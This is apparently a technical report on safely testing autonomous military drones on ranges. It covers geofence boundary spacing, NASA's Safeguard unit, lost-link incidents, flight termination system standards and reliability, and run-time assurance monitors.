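GUARDIAN advises an operator, so it helps only while the operator can still control the drone. It therefore suits a transit on a fixed route, with the autonomy switched off or tightly limited until the drone reaches the second area. Testing the drone's ability to choose its own route across the gap would require a safeguard that works without the operator.

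### The dispute over access

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, citing feedback from vendors, said in August 2026 that a company could wait 12 to 18 months for a range test, according to DefenseScoop's *Army attempting to cut tech-testing wait times down to 30 days* (2026). He promised access within 30 days for any company "capable of getting to a range". Abby Denburg, president of the missile start-up Covenant Industries, argued that simulation cannot replace what engineers learn from flying real hardware. Driscoll blamed bureaucracy for the delay but did not explain which hurdles caused it, so it is unclear how much came from safety reviews and how much from contracts and full range schedules.

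Defense Daily reports that the Navy found flights harder to schedule as its drone fleet grew, because federal rules kept drones away from crewed aircraft. Long-range weapons are also difficult to test. In *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*, Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2025), writing partly from experience in naval testing, point out that much range equipment needs a direct radio path to the weapon, but ground links become unreliable beyond the radio horizon, typically 40 to 60 km away. Relay aircraft can extend the link, but they need crews, refuelling and radio frequencies that are already scarce.

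The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July memorandum from the Secretary of Defense, calls for faster testing and states that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". It orders base commanders to work with the Federal Aviation Administration to remove "inappropriate range restrictions", speed up approval of radio frequencies, and create drone training areas that include live fire and swarm testing. Officials who control restricted airspace must reduce congestion and share the airspace between the services, "with appropriate separation for safety". The memorandum gave the military departments 90 days to name at least three national ranges for "deep" drone training, including one with airspace over water.

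The memorandum also lets colonels and Navy captains who command units test small, non-lethal autonomous drones in "controlled environments", in coordination with the base commander. It does not define a controlled environment or an inappropriate restriction. It gives commanders little guidance for telling a pointless form from a buffer zone that protects a nearby road, and they could use it to drop either.

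By late 2026 the services had opened more ranges. In February, about four months after the deadline, the Pentagon named the Michigan centre a national range for drone training. In August the Army offered companies five sites, four in the United States and one in Morocco, and stopped requiring them to have an existing government contract. One of these sites, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, has nearly 8,000 square miles of restricted airspace (Barnett, 2026, *ATEC*). Seck (2026), in *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*, reported in October that the Air Force was joining the effort. Later that month the Army added two sites in Indiana (Brest, 2026, *Army expands test ranges available for drone companies in Indiana*).

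The 30-day promise remains a goal, and the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026) warns that limited capacity may prevent a company from getting the place or date it wants. The reforms it describes deal with scheduling: an online booking site and a staff member to guide each applicant. A firm with new autonomy software still has to show that the range can contain the system running it, and a quicker booking leaves less time to prepare that evidence.

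More test sites should shorten the wait to test small drones, which can use separate ranges at the same time. Extra sites help less with long-range weapons, because small ranges in different states cannot be joined into one large one. The U.S. Navy says the services need large, unbroken areas for longer-range weapons, and it has extended its California study area to the north, south and west partly for that reason.

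## Geofences and lost-link behaviour

When a drone could fly beyond the ground a range has cleared, the range usually relies on a geofence to keep it over the cleared area. Engineers draw several boundaries, one inside another, and leave enough room beyond each for the action it triggers. A single boundary at the edge of the range would trigger that action too late, because a fast drone needs kilometres to turn round and its wreckage keeps moving forwards as it falls.

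### Nested boundaries

Suppose the hypothetical jet drone is heading for the edge of its range. It first reaches the warning line, where the system alerts the operator and the autonomy software, and either can still choose how to turn away. At the turn-back line, the geofence overrides both and commands a turn, although a slower drone might hover or land instead. If the drone still reaches the termination line, the safety team assumes nobody can control it and the flight ends. The outermost line is the range limit, which neither the drone nor its wreckage should cross.

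European rules for civil drones use a similar layout. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, the German government's platform for drone operators, describe three zones that applicants for some authorisations have to define. The drone is supposed to stay in the "flight geography". The "contingency volume" around this zone leaves room to stop, turn back or release a parachute. The "ground risk buffer" is a strip of ground beyond that, in case the drone leaves the contingency volume.

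### How far apart the lines must be

The termination line has to be far enough inside the range for the wreck to land within the limit:

Distance from termination line to range limit = speed × delay + fall distance + position error

Ignoring drag and wind, an object takes about 35 seconds to fall from 6,000 metres. A drone that was flying at 150 metres per second travels 5.2 km forwards in that time. If the termination system takes two seconds to act, the drone covers another 300 metres, and the measured position may be wrong by 30 metres. The termination line therefore sits about 5.6 km inside the range limit. On a range 40 km wide, with a line on each side, the drone has about 29 km to fly in.

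At 300 metres per second the distance grows to 11.1 km and leaves about 18 km. If the range is square, the drone loses space along both its length and width, so it can use about 52% of the area at the lower speed and 20% at the higher one.

A person who orders termination needs more room than an automatic system. With a ten-second delay instead of two, the line for the slower drone moves another 1.2 km inwards. In the earlier example, the safety officer ordered termination when this drone was 2 km from the edge. Falling from 6,000 metres, the wreck would have landed about 3 km outside the range.

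The turn-back line has to be even further inside the edge, because a drone flying straight at the edge travels forwards by one full turn radius before its path is parallel to the edge. The radius of a level turn is the speed squared, divided by 9.81 times the tangent of the bank angle. At a 45-degree bank, this is 2.3 km at 150 metres per second and 9.2 km at 300. The table adds this distance and another two-second delay.

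| Speed and height | Termination line to range limit | Width between termination lines | Width between turn-back lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m/s at 6,000 m | 5.6 km | 29 km | 24 km |
| 300 m/s at 6,000 m | 11.1 km | 18 km | None |
| 150 m/s at 1,500 m | 3.0 km | 34 km | 29 km |
| 300 m/s at 1,500 m | 5.9 km | 28 km | 9 km |

In the second row, each turn-back line would be 20.9 km from its own edge, which is past the middle of the range. The drone could still fly fast and high along a planned route down the length of a longer range, but it could not choose its own path across this one. Free manoeuvre at both high speed and high altitude is therefore the first part of the test envelope to be lost. A steeper bank of 60 degrees would help a little by opening a strip about 6 km wide.

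Geofence lines also interrupt behaviour that testers may want to watch. If the geofence turns the drone back, testers can't tell whether the autonomy software would have turned it back by itself. They can avoid this by giving the software a mock boundary in the middle of the range, where crossing it does no harm, and keeping the real lines further out.

The 5.6 km estimate holds only if the termination system makes the drone drop. A drone that loses its engine but keeps its wings can glide, and with a glide ratio of ten to one it would travel 60 km from 6,000 metres. If a heavy wreck does drop, drag usually shortens the horizontal distance it travels, but a tailwind can lengthen it.

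The same kind of calculation applies to small civil drones. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool based on the German regulator's guide, calculates the width of the contingency volume by adding position errors, speed multiplied by reaction time, and the distance the manoeuvre takes.

### NASA's separate containment unit

Many commercial drones have a geofence inside the autopilot, the computer that flies them. It is cheap and adds no weight, but it usually runs on the same processor and operating system as the rest of the autopilot. A fault that makes the drone fly away can therefore disable the geofence too. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes an alternative that engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built for small and midsize drones. Safeguard is a separate unit that runs its own software and checks the drone's position without relying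 on the autopilot.

Before a flight, the operator loads the boundaries and a few numbers that describe how the drone moves. The boundaries are polygons, with one "stay-in" region and any number of "stay-out" regions, such as the airspace above a building. A flight plan is optional. During the flight, Safeguard uses two methods to check whether the drone is inside each polygon. One draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone.

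Safeguard also estimates the greatest distance the drone could travel after termination and places its terminate boundary that far from the limit. The warning boundary is further in, at a distance that depends on the same estimate multiplied by a factor greater than one that the operator can adjust. Both boundaries move away from the limit when the drone speeds up and closer to it when the drone slows down, so the drone can use some of the space that a fixed boundary set for top speed would exclude.

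The unit has two outputs. The warning signal normally goes to the autopilot or another system that can steer the drone, so it can serve as both a warning and a turn-back command. The terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism, such as a parachute release or a switch that cuts power to the motors, because the autopilot may be the part that has failed. The electricity supply is harder to separate, and under the design criteria engineers should examine any dependence the unit has on the drone's power, data links or autopilot. A containment unit with its own battery would keep working after an electrical failure aboard the drone.

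The main reason to trust Safeguard is its simplicity, since engineers can check a small program that compares a position with a polygon. The team wrote the software to NASA's Class B standard, which covers mission-critical uncrewed spacecraft. They also used formal methods, which prove mathematically that an algorithm meets its specification, and in the process found boundary shapes that could have caused errors. Because thousands of real crashes were impractical, the team varied the inputs and failures in simulation. The proofs cover the boundary calculations, but not whether someone loaded the right boundary or whether the estimate of the drone's fall is correct.

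In the first set of flights that Young and colleagues describe, a drone crossed the edge of a rectangle "numerous times" while Safeguard recorded its outputs without controlling anything. Safeguard produced no false alarms and no missed detections. In the second set, an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 metres per second, 30 metres above a road, on a route that led into a prohibited zone. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away three times. The later attempts were slower, so the drone got closer before each warning. The team then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing at the terminate boundary, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

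These results support the design at low speed but are much weaker evidence for a jet. A drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second travels only about 20 metres horizontally as it falls. The simulated autopilot failure ended in a landing, to spare the drone, so it did not test the fall estimate. Young and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate needed more work, especially for wind, and suggest assuming the worst forecast wind or cancelling take-off above a set wind speed. The successes are also too few to establish a failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails no more than once in 100 emergencies, testers need about 300 realistic trials without a failure.

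NASA later flew Safeguard as part of a larger safety system. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes 115 flights between August 2021 and October 2023 over an empty range with virtual buildings and crowds. In the first 61, the system only logged what it would have done, and in the other 54 it could change the autopilot's flight mode. Safeguard continuously predicted the path the drone would take as it fell if it lost all power. If that path crossed a boundary, the system commanded the autopilot to land.

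That arrangement is less independent than the earlier design, because a failed autopilot might not carry out the command. The flights are therefore better evidence that the predictions and warnings work together than that the system can contain a drone whose autopilot has failed. The crew could disconnect the research computers by radio, a sensible precaution because a faulty monitor can also send a drone the wrong way.

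### When the position is wrong

Most geofence systems use satellite navigation to determine the vehicle's position. Buildings can block or reflect the signals, and a jammer can drown them out. Spoofing, which means sending false signals, can make a receiver report the wrong position. The Safeguard prototype therefore also used Locata, a network of small ground transmitters that works independently of GPS. A test range can install similar transmitters.

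A second source of position data helps the unit detect an error, but it doesn't show which source is right. If one source puts the drone 10 km inside the range and the other puts it 1 km from the edge, the cautious rule is to act as if the drone is 1 km from the edge. Under this rule, a fault in either source can end a good flight, and testers may be pressed to loosen the rule after losing a few expensive drones.

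In the flights that Ancel and colleagues report, the system judged navigation quality by the number of satellites and the estimated error. The warning levels were eight satellites and 5 metres, and the failure levels were six satellites and 10 metres. Navigation failure triggered an immediate landing. These checks detect a weak signal better than a false one, since a spoofed receiver can show plenty of satellites and a small estimated error when its position is kilometres off.

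An independent position source can also allow tests under a wider range of conditions. If the team testing the scout drone had used ground transmitters or radar that the jammer did not affect, it would have had a stronger case for keeping its run under satellite jamming.

### When the boundary is wrong

Even with perfect position data, a geofence fails if somebody enters the wrong coordinates. ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017), a report by Australia's transport accident investigator, describes how one wrong letter sent a 25 kg helicopter drone away from a beach at Ballina, New South Wales, during a test flight in September 2016.

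The pilot had loaded a map image into the ground station and entered the latitude and longitude of two points so that the software could work out every other position. The software defaulted to the northern hemisphere, and the south-eastern point was entered with a northern latitude. The pilot then dragged the "home" icon into place. The icon looked right on the screen, but its stored coordinates were in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 km north of the beach.

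The error did no harm while the pilot flew manually. After about seven minutes the control link failed, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the lost-link routine sent the drone towards its programmed home, as designed. The drone did not respond to the pilot's controls, and searchers never found it.

The pilot and an observer both said they had checked every waypoint. A page on the ground station showed the length of the planned flight, which could have exposed the mistake, but the operator's checklist did not include that page. A geofence drawn on the same map might not have helped either. If one corner had been in the wrong hemisphere, the fence could have stretched across the equator, and the drone would have stayed inside it until its battery ran out. The boundary and the home point therefore need separate sources, or at least a check against something independent of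 the map, such as the launch position or the drone's endurance of about an hour.

A boundary that was correct when the team loaded it can also be out of date by take-off. Suppose a range splits its airspace into two blocks to fit in a second test, but the first drone still carries the undivided boundary. It can fly into the neighbouring block without triggering its geofence. The aviation data standards that Safeguard's designers adopted require evidence that data are up to date, accurate and traceable to their origin. Safeguard receives its boundaries before flight, so if the permitted area shrank during a flight, the crew would have to keep the drone out of the closed part themselves or land it and load a new boundary.

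### What happens when the link fails

When a drone loses contact with its operator, its lost-link routine may make it fly home, circle until the link returns, go to a chosen landing site or land at once. Flying home brings the drone back to its crew, but also to an airfield with people on it. Circling gives engineers time to restore the link, but only until the fuel runs out. Landing at once is safe only over empty ground.

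The best response to a lost link depends on what else has failed. In the NASA flights, a drone that lost only the pilot's radio link headed for an assigned landing point. If it had also lost navigation, it would have landed where it was, because it could not reliably find that point. A separate check allowed the trip only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation and valid landing coordinates. The coordinate check would need a distance limit to catch an error like the one at Ballina.

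The Range Commanders Council wants ranges to verify that the lost-link routine stays within the permitted heights as well as the side boundaries. A drone that climbs to regain its link could otherwise enter airspace above the range. On an L-shaped range, a drone flying straight home can also pass over land outside the boundary.

A drone can fly much further than its published range if its lost-link routine fails. Fortune (2017) reported that the US Army lost an RQ-7 Shadow during a training flight from Fort Huachuca, Arizona. A hiker found it ten days later in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, about 600 miles away. The Shadow's normal range was 77 miles. The Army did not explain the loss, so it is not clear which safeguard failed.

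Losing the link also leaves the safety team with less information. In April 2026 a US Navy MQ-4C Triton signalled a lost link before it disappeared over the Persian Gulf, according to The Aviationist's *MQ-4 Triton Disappears over Persian Gulf after Squawking Comms Link Loss* (2026). TWZ (2026) later reported that the crash had been confirmed and that the aircraft had seemed to be heading back to base before it suddenly lost height. Neither outlet established the cause. This was an operational flight, but a range would have the same difficulty telling a healthy drone returning home from a failing one, unless the range's own radar or cameras could still follow the aircraft.

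Developers of an autonomous drone may want it to continue its mission after losing its link, while the range wants it to stop and return. An immediate return would end the test just as the behaviour of interest begins. The range can let the drone continue for a set time if an onboard unit can contain it without help from the ground. Otherwise the team can only simulate the loss, by keeping the link up and having the operator send no commands except in an emergency.

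### The Fire Scout flight towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes), at Webster Field in Maryland. The helicopter was following a programmed route when controllers lost contact with it, about 75 minutes after take-off. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said it should have returned to the airfield and landed, but this "did not happen as planned". It flew north-west instead, towards Washington.

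The Fire Scout flew about 20 nautical miles (37 km) in the wrong direction, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010), and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city and reported that controllers lost contact with it for about 20 minutes. If it covered the 37 km in that time, it was a little over half an hour from Washington at that speed.

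Admiral James Winnefeld, who commanded the military's homeland defence headquarters, was watching from its operations centre. In CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*, he recalled weighing whether to let the helicopter cross the capital region, hope that it ran out of fuel over a field, or shoot it down. The options he listed did not include a command to end the flight. As with the runaway Hellcat in 1956, the military was about to send fighters after its own test aircraft when the Navy regained control by switching to another ground control station.

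The second ground station was a useful backup for the broken link, but it was used only after the helicopter had left its area. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that allowed the aircraft to deviate from its programmed procedures. A geofence in the same software might have failed along with the lost-link routine, but a separate unit with its own position source and a way to end the flight would not have depended on that software.

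The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and a Navy spokesman said nothing similar had happened before. By the method used earlier for crash rates, 1,000 hours without such a failure rule out only rates above about one per 330 hours. They were even weaker evidence that the lost-link routine worked, because it runs only when the link fails. A better test is to cut the link deliberately, many times and from different parts of the route, while the range has another way to stop the aircraft.

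The Navy grounded the Fire Scouts, restricted their operation and developed a software fix. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reported that flights would resume on 20 September in Yuma, Arizona, instead of at Webster Field. The fix addressed the known fault, and moving the flights away from Washington reduced the harm any remaining faults could do.

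## Flight termination systems

A flight termination system (FTS) lets a range end a flight without relying on the vehicle's own controls, which the Navy had no way to do over Palmdale in 1956. A typical system has a radio receiver or an onboard computer to start the termination, its own battery, an arming device that guards against accidental firing, and a mechanism that brings the vehicle down. The range also has to track the vehicle and receive data on its condition to know when to use the system.

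Most American ranges use the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319. Esrange, a rocket range in northern Sweden, follows it with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*. The standard applies once a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a flight termination system (FTS). Termination must be irrevocable, and the falling vehicle must not endanger any protected area, even in the worst wind.

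### Ways to end a flight

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the engine | Simple and cheap | A winged aircraft can glide on for many kilometres |
| Lock the control surfaces | Makes an aircraft spin or dive, without explosives | Usually destroys the aircraft |
| Release a parachute | Softens the impact and may save the vehicle | The vehicle drifts with the wind |
| Break up the vehicle | Stops a solid rocket motor, which has no off switch | Scatters debris and puts explosives near the ground crew |

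Cutting the power is enough for a small quadcopter, which drops almost at once. RCC 319 requires that, after termination, an aircraft cannot glide and a helicopter cannot autorotate (descend slowly on a rotor turned by the passing air). Engineers therefore often cut the engine and fix the control surfaces in a position that makes stable flight impossible. According to the standard, this may be preferable to explosives for aircraft.

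A parachute protects the drone and anyone it lands on, but the range can have to clear a longer strip downwind than it would for a free fall. If the hypothetical jet drone comes down by parachute from 6,000 metres at 6 metres per second, it takes about 17 minutes to land, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 10 km. In the earlier example, the same drone travelled 5.2 km horizontally when it fell without a parachute.

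Solid rocket motors are the main reason flight termination systems carry explosives. A charge splits the motor's casing, the pressure inside escapes, and the thrust stops or becomes too erratic to carry the motor far. The charge must not detonate the propellant, but it must break the propellant into pieces too small to cause a dangerous explosion when they hit the ground.

### Termination by command

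In command termination, a range officer watches the vehicle's position and sends a radio command to end the flight if the vehicle is about to leave the permitted area. The officer can compare the radar with the vehicle's own data and recognise a faulty display. This takes time, so the termination line for a human decision is further inside the range.

On American ranges, safety staff operate the termination controls, and developers cannot trigger the system without their approval. This sensibly keeps the decision away from people who want the vehicle back. The 2023 draft of the European standard for civil drones, EN 4709-006 in the *Aerospace series*, warns that remote pilots may not terminate in time because they fear losing the aircraft. For one of the two drone classes it covers, the draft requires a way to limit the damage on impact, partly to make pilots less reluctant to terminate.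 The standard went to a formal vote in April 2026.

The command also has to reach the vehicle. Early systems monitored a continuous signal from the ground and could end the flight if the signal was lost for longer than a set time. This protects the public when the link fails, but testers can lose a healthy vehicle if a hill or a badly placed antenna interrupts the signal.

RCC 319 specifically requires vehicles that pilot themselves to have at least two ways to terminate flight, one of which must be a radio link reserved for that purpose. If that link fails, the vehicle must still stay inside the cleared hazard area. A test of how a drone navigates behind a ridge may therefore end when the ridge blocks the termination link, regardless of what the drone's software was about to do.

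### Termination by onboard rules

An autonomous FTS determines aboard the vehicle whether to end the flight. It calculates the vehicle's position from satellite receivers and motion sensors, then compares the result with boundaries and rules that the range approved before the flight. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the FTS ends the flight without waiting for a command.

The term "autonomous flight termination system" is confusing in a test of autonomous vehicles. The termination system follows fixed rules and does not choose a route or target, so engineers can list in advance the conditions that should trigger it. It must also be separate from the autonomous system under test, which should have no way to change the flight boundary or switch the termination system off.

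Space launch programs adopted autonomous flight termination first. NASA flew an early test unit on a small research rocket from White Sands in April 2006. The US Space Force, which runs the country's main launch ranges, set October 2025 as the deadline for launches there to switch. Agte and colleagues, in their 2025 article on testing beyond line of sight, describe autonomous termination as standard equipment for NASA and Space Force launches. Autonomous termination removes the need for much of the radar and radio equipment along the flight path, which bad weather can disrupt. A Space Force colonel they cite also blamed disruptions on animals that dig and chew near the radars.

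The same article proposes autonomous termination for weapons that fly beyond the horizon, where a ground transmitter can't reach them directly. Satellites could relay the command, but nobody has settled how to certify commercial satellite networks for a command on which public safety depends. The relay delay is a weaker objection. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back, and a missile flying at 1,500 metres per second covers 360 metres in that time, which is small compared with the distance it covers while a person reacts.

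*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a trial flight on 13 September 2025 that carried a missile's termination unit aboard a crewed NASA aircraft. The pilots deliberately crossed virtual boundaries, and the unit issued termination commands after the crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite navigation. It also disabled itself at a "gate", a preset line beyond which its rules no longer allowed termination. The flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods.

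The trial is good evidence that the unit applied its rules correctly. It is weaker evidence about the hardware, because a crewed aircraft doesn't shake or accelerate like a missile. The article also doesn't report how many times the aircraft crossed a boundary.

Fixed rules can end a test that a range officer would have let continue. Under the rules in the NASA trial, a long loss of satellite navigation triggers termination. In the scout drone's run under jamming, the unit would bring the drone down just as the team began to learn how the drone's software handled the jamming. Motion sensors can cover a short loss of signal, but their position error grows over time. For a longer run, the team would need a position source that the jammer cannot affect, or a range officer with radar and a working command link.

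### The 0.999 requirement

RCC 319 calls for a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. This means the system should work at least 999 times in 1,000, and a less reliable system should have no more than a 5% chance of producing equally strong evidence.

Engineers who wanted to prove this by trial alone would need a long run without a failure. If the true reliability is 0.999, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.999<sup>n</sup>. The run has to be long enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

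n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That requires 2,995 trials without a failure. One failure raises the required number to about 4,740. If each trial destroyed a $100,000 drone, even a run with no failures would cost about $300 million.

The Range Commanders Council considers the requirement met if the system complies with the rest of the standard. Designers build in margins for heat, vibration and the violent motion of a vehicle out of control. Testers check the components that will fly and put samples through harsher conditions than they expect in flight. They check the complete system before launch.

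Much of an FTS's reliability comes from redundancy. Suppose an FTS has two identical chains, each with its own receiver and battery, and either one can end the flight. If each chain works 97% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail in 9 emergencies out of 10,000, which meets the 0.999 target. Testers need only 99 trials without a failure to show 97% reliability for one chain with 95% confidence. But if a shared cause disabled both chains in even one emergency out of 500, the system would miss the target.

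RCC 319 specifies where duplicated parts go as well as how many there are. They need separate cables and power sources, and as much distance between them as the vehicle allows. Where possible, they also need different orientations, so a shock that breaks one relay may not break the other. One exception allows a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot to have only one independent termination path and use its ordinary control link as the second, provided the ordinary link cannot override the independent one.

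The 0.999 figure is a prediction based on this engineering, and few systems will ever have enough real terminations to confirm it. It also doesn't account for an officer who hesitates or a boundary entered incorrectly. A commander should be wary of using 1 in 1,000 as the failure rate of the whole safeguard when calculating casualty risk.

The European draft requires much less statistical evidence. Testers activate the system ten times on the ground and 20 times in flight, and all 30 activations must succeed. By the same method, 20 successful flights show a reliability of at least only about 86% with 95% confidence, and all 30 activations show at least about 90%. In many of the flight trials, testers may record the termination signal instead of letting it cut the power, so the drone need not come down. The draft relies heavily on a design review to show that no single failure can both make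 termination necessary and prevent it. This is reasonable for a light drone over a controlled area, but it would be weak evidence for a fast jet near a town.

American launch rules also make some allowance for lower stakes. Federal Aviation Administration guidance in the Federal Register (2025) sets out a way to approve single-use termination systems below the "highly reliable" class. Its first version does not cover the software in automated units, which autonomous termination depends on most.

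### Missed and false termination

An FTS can fail to end a dangerous flight, or it can end a safe one. Changes that make one error less likely often make the other more likely. The table shows the two chains from the last example, assuming each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of firing by mistake.

| Arrangement | Misses a real emergency | Ends a safe flight |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
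| Two chains, either can terminate | 9 in 10,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Two chains, both must agree | About 6 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Ranges generally favour the second arrangement because a missed termination can kill people outside the test. RCC 319 bars any single fault that could cause a false termination and create an unacceptable safety risk. If the fault would only make the mission fail, the organisation running the test may formally accept it. The European draft excludes false activations from its definition of reliability.

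Without requiring both chains to agree, engineers can reduce false terminations by keeping the system disarmed until a set phase of the flight and by adding electrical and mechanical interlocks. But each addition is another part that has to work in an emergency. The range should assume that a false termination could happen anywhere along the route, including above the test crew or in front of a chase aircraft.

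### The Global Hawk lost to a test signal

On 29 March 1999 the US Air Force lost a Global Hawk, a jet-powered reconnaissance drone with a 35-metre wingspan, because its flight termination system activated. About 20 minutes after taking off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the drone was flying over the neighbouring China Lake range when it rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived into the desert as the crew of an F-16 chase plane watched. According to Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers*, the drone had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral.

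The command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which the aviation journalist Guy Norris says was more than 250 km away. The Air Force's accident report, summarised in RAND's history of the flight-test programme, *Innovative Development*, found that staff at Nellis were preparing for the drone's first demonstration exercise and did not know that a Global Hawk was already flying over China Lake. When they tested the termination code, the drone "responded exactly as designed".

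The drone's height made this possible. It was at 41,000 feet (about 12,500 metres), according to the Associated Press (1999). Over flat ground, a radio signal from the surface can reach an aircraft at that height from about 460 km away, compared with about 70 km for one at 300 metres. The Air Force had divided its ranges into areas for coordinating radio frequencies, and Flight International reported that Edwards and Nellis were in different areas and didn't have to coordinate their daily operations. That arrangement did not account for a drone that could receive signals from both.

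Reports differ on what Edwards was transmitting. The Associated Press wrote that the drone climbed so high that it lost the Edwards signal and picked up the one from Nellis, but Flight International reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating.

The schedule may also have contributed. On a Monday, the contractor, Ryan, was repeating a flight it had abandoned three days earlier. The accident report found that Ryan had not followed the notification procedures for the revised mission. Some participants told RAND that Ryan had informed the right office at Edwards, but the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave that day. RAND could not determine whether Ryan's leading role in the tests contributed.

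Nobody was hurt, and NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that the wreck fell inside restricted airspace. Keeping the area empty protected people when another safeguard failed. The crash destroyed a $45 million aircraft and the programme's only complete set of sensors, and flight tests stopped for six weeks. RAND found that without those sensors, the later tests could not adequately assess the drone's optical and infrared cameras.

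The accident report noted that no one, in the aircraft or on the ground, could disregard the mistaken command. This was sound design, because a termination command that the vehicle or its operator could override would offer little protection against a runaway vehicle. Protection against mistaken commands has to come earlier, by making sure that a vehicle accepts commands only from the range responsible for it.

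The Air Force changed its procedures and the Global Hawk's termination arrangements. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) records a second loss in November 2001, when a false termination destroyed an Army target missile about 55 seconds into its flight. Tow's *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (2011) lists both accidents among the reasons American ranges developed an encrypted system. Encryption blocks stray signals and commands from outsiders. On its own, it may not stop an operator at another range from sending a genuine command to the wrong aircraft, so the ranges still have to tell each other what they are flying.

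### Flying without a termination system

A full FTS can cost more than a small drone and weigh too much for it to carry. The range's safety office may let the drone fly without one if other limits keep the danger inside the cleared area. RCC 319 also allows case-by-case approval of small vehicles that have no room for physically separate duplicate FTS components.

The most dependable substitute is to limit how far the drone can go. A battery that lasts three minutes instead of 15 limits the small drone in the earlier example to 3.6 kilometres in still air and reduces the area it can reach from about 1,020 square kilometres to 41. A tether limits the distance further. These measures work even if every computer aboard fails, but they rule out long searches and distant targets.

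A geofence leaves the drone freer to move, and a separate receiver that cuts the motors is an inexpensive backup in case the autopilot fails. The receiver lacks the testing and redundancy that RCC 319 requires, so the range should still keep people away from anywhere the drone could reach if the receiver failed.

The weight of an FTS changes how a small drone flies, and so changes what the team is testing. Suppose a 2 kg quadcopter carries a 300 g termination kit. Hovering power rises roughly with weight to the exponent 1.5, so the drone needs about 23% more power to hover, and its flight time on the same battery falls by about 19%. It also accelerates and stops more slowly. Software that learned to fly a 2 kg drone in simulation may steer the heavier one badly, and testers could mistake this for a fault in the software's decisions.

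The kit also takes up space, often replacing the warhead in a missile. On a small drone it may displace a sensor or part of the battery, and its antennas can interfere with other radios. The unit in the 2025 NASA trial saved space and weight by omitting some of the separate equipment that command termination needs. Designers who combine termination and telemetry in one package have to show that a telemetry fault cannot disable the terminator.

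Testers can account for the extra weight of a flight termination system by including it in the simulator before they train the flight software. They can also compare flights with and without the system, using a large empty area and a battery that allows only a short flight when the system is removed. Those flights show how the lighter drone handles, but they are too short to test its behaviour on a long mission.

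## Run-time assurance monitors

A flight termination system protects people by ending the flight, which often destroys the vehicle. A run-time assurance (RTA) monitor acts earlier, overriding the autonomy software's unsafe commands so that neither the vehicle nor the test is lost. The Department of Defense guidebook describes RTA as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy software, one that always responds the same way to the same inputs.

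The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a well-known monitor that protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g, or nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce a tutorial on such monitors. Auto GCAS works without information about why the aircraft is diving, so the same design can guard against bad commands from software.

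### How the parts work together

A basic monitor goes through four steps, over and over, during a flight:

1. The untrusted autonomy, which engineers call the primary controller, sends a command such as a turn or a dive.
2. The trusted monitor works out whether the vehicle could still recover after following that command.
3. The backup controller keeps a simple escape manoeuvre ready, such as Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up.
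4. A switch passes on the autonomy's command if the monitor finds it safe, and the backup's command if not.

The second step is the hardest because a vehicle can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time. The monitor therefore has to limit combinations of position and speed.

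Engineers can calculate the safe combinations before the flight, which leaves little work for the onboard computer but is difficult for complicated vehicles. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the escape manoeuvre in flight and step in just before the manoeuvre would no longer work. This works better when the surroundings change, but it needs an accurate model of the vehicle, and errors grow as the prediction gets longer.

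Engineers can trust the monitor more than the autonomy because the monitor's task is much simpler. According to the tutorial, they also don't have to verify the monitor again each time developers change the autonomy. But this benefit depends on the vehicle staying the same. For example, a heavy termination kit will make a drone climb and turn less sharply, so the monitor's escape manoeuvre may no longer work.

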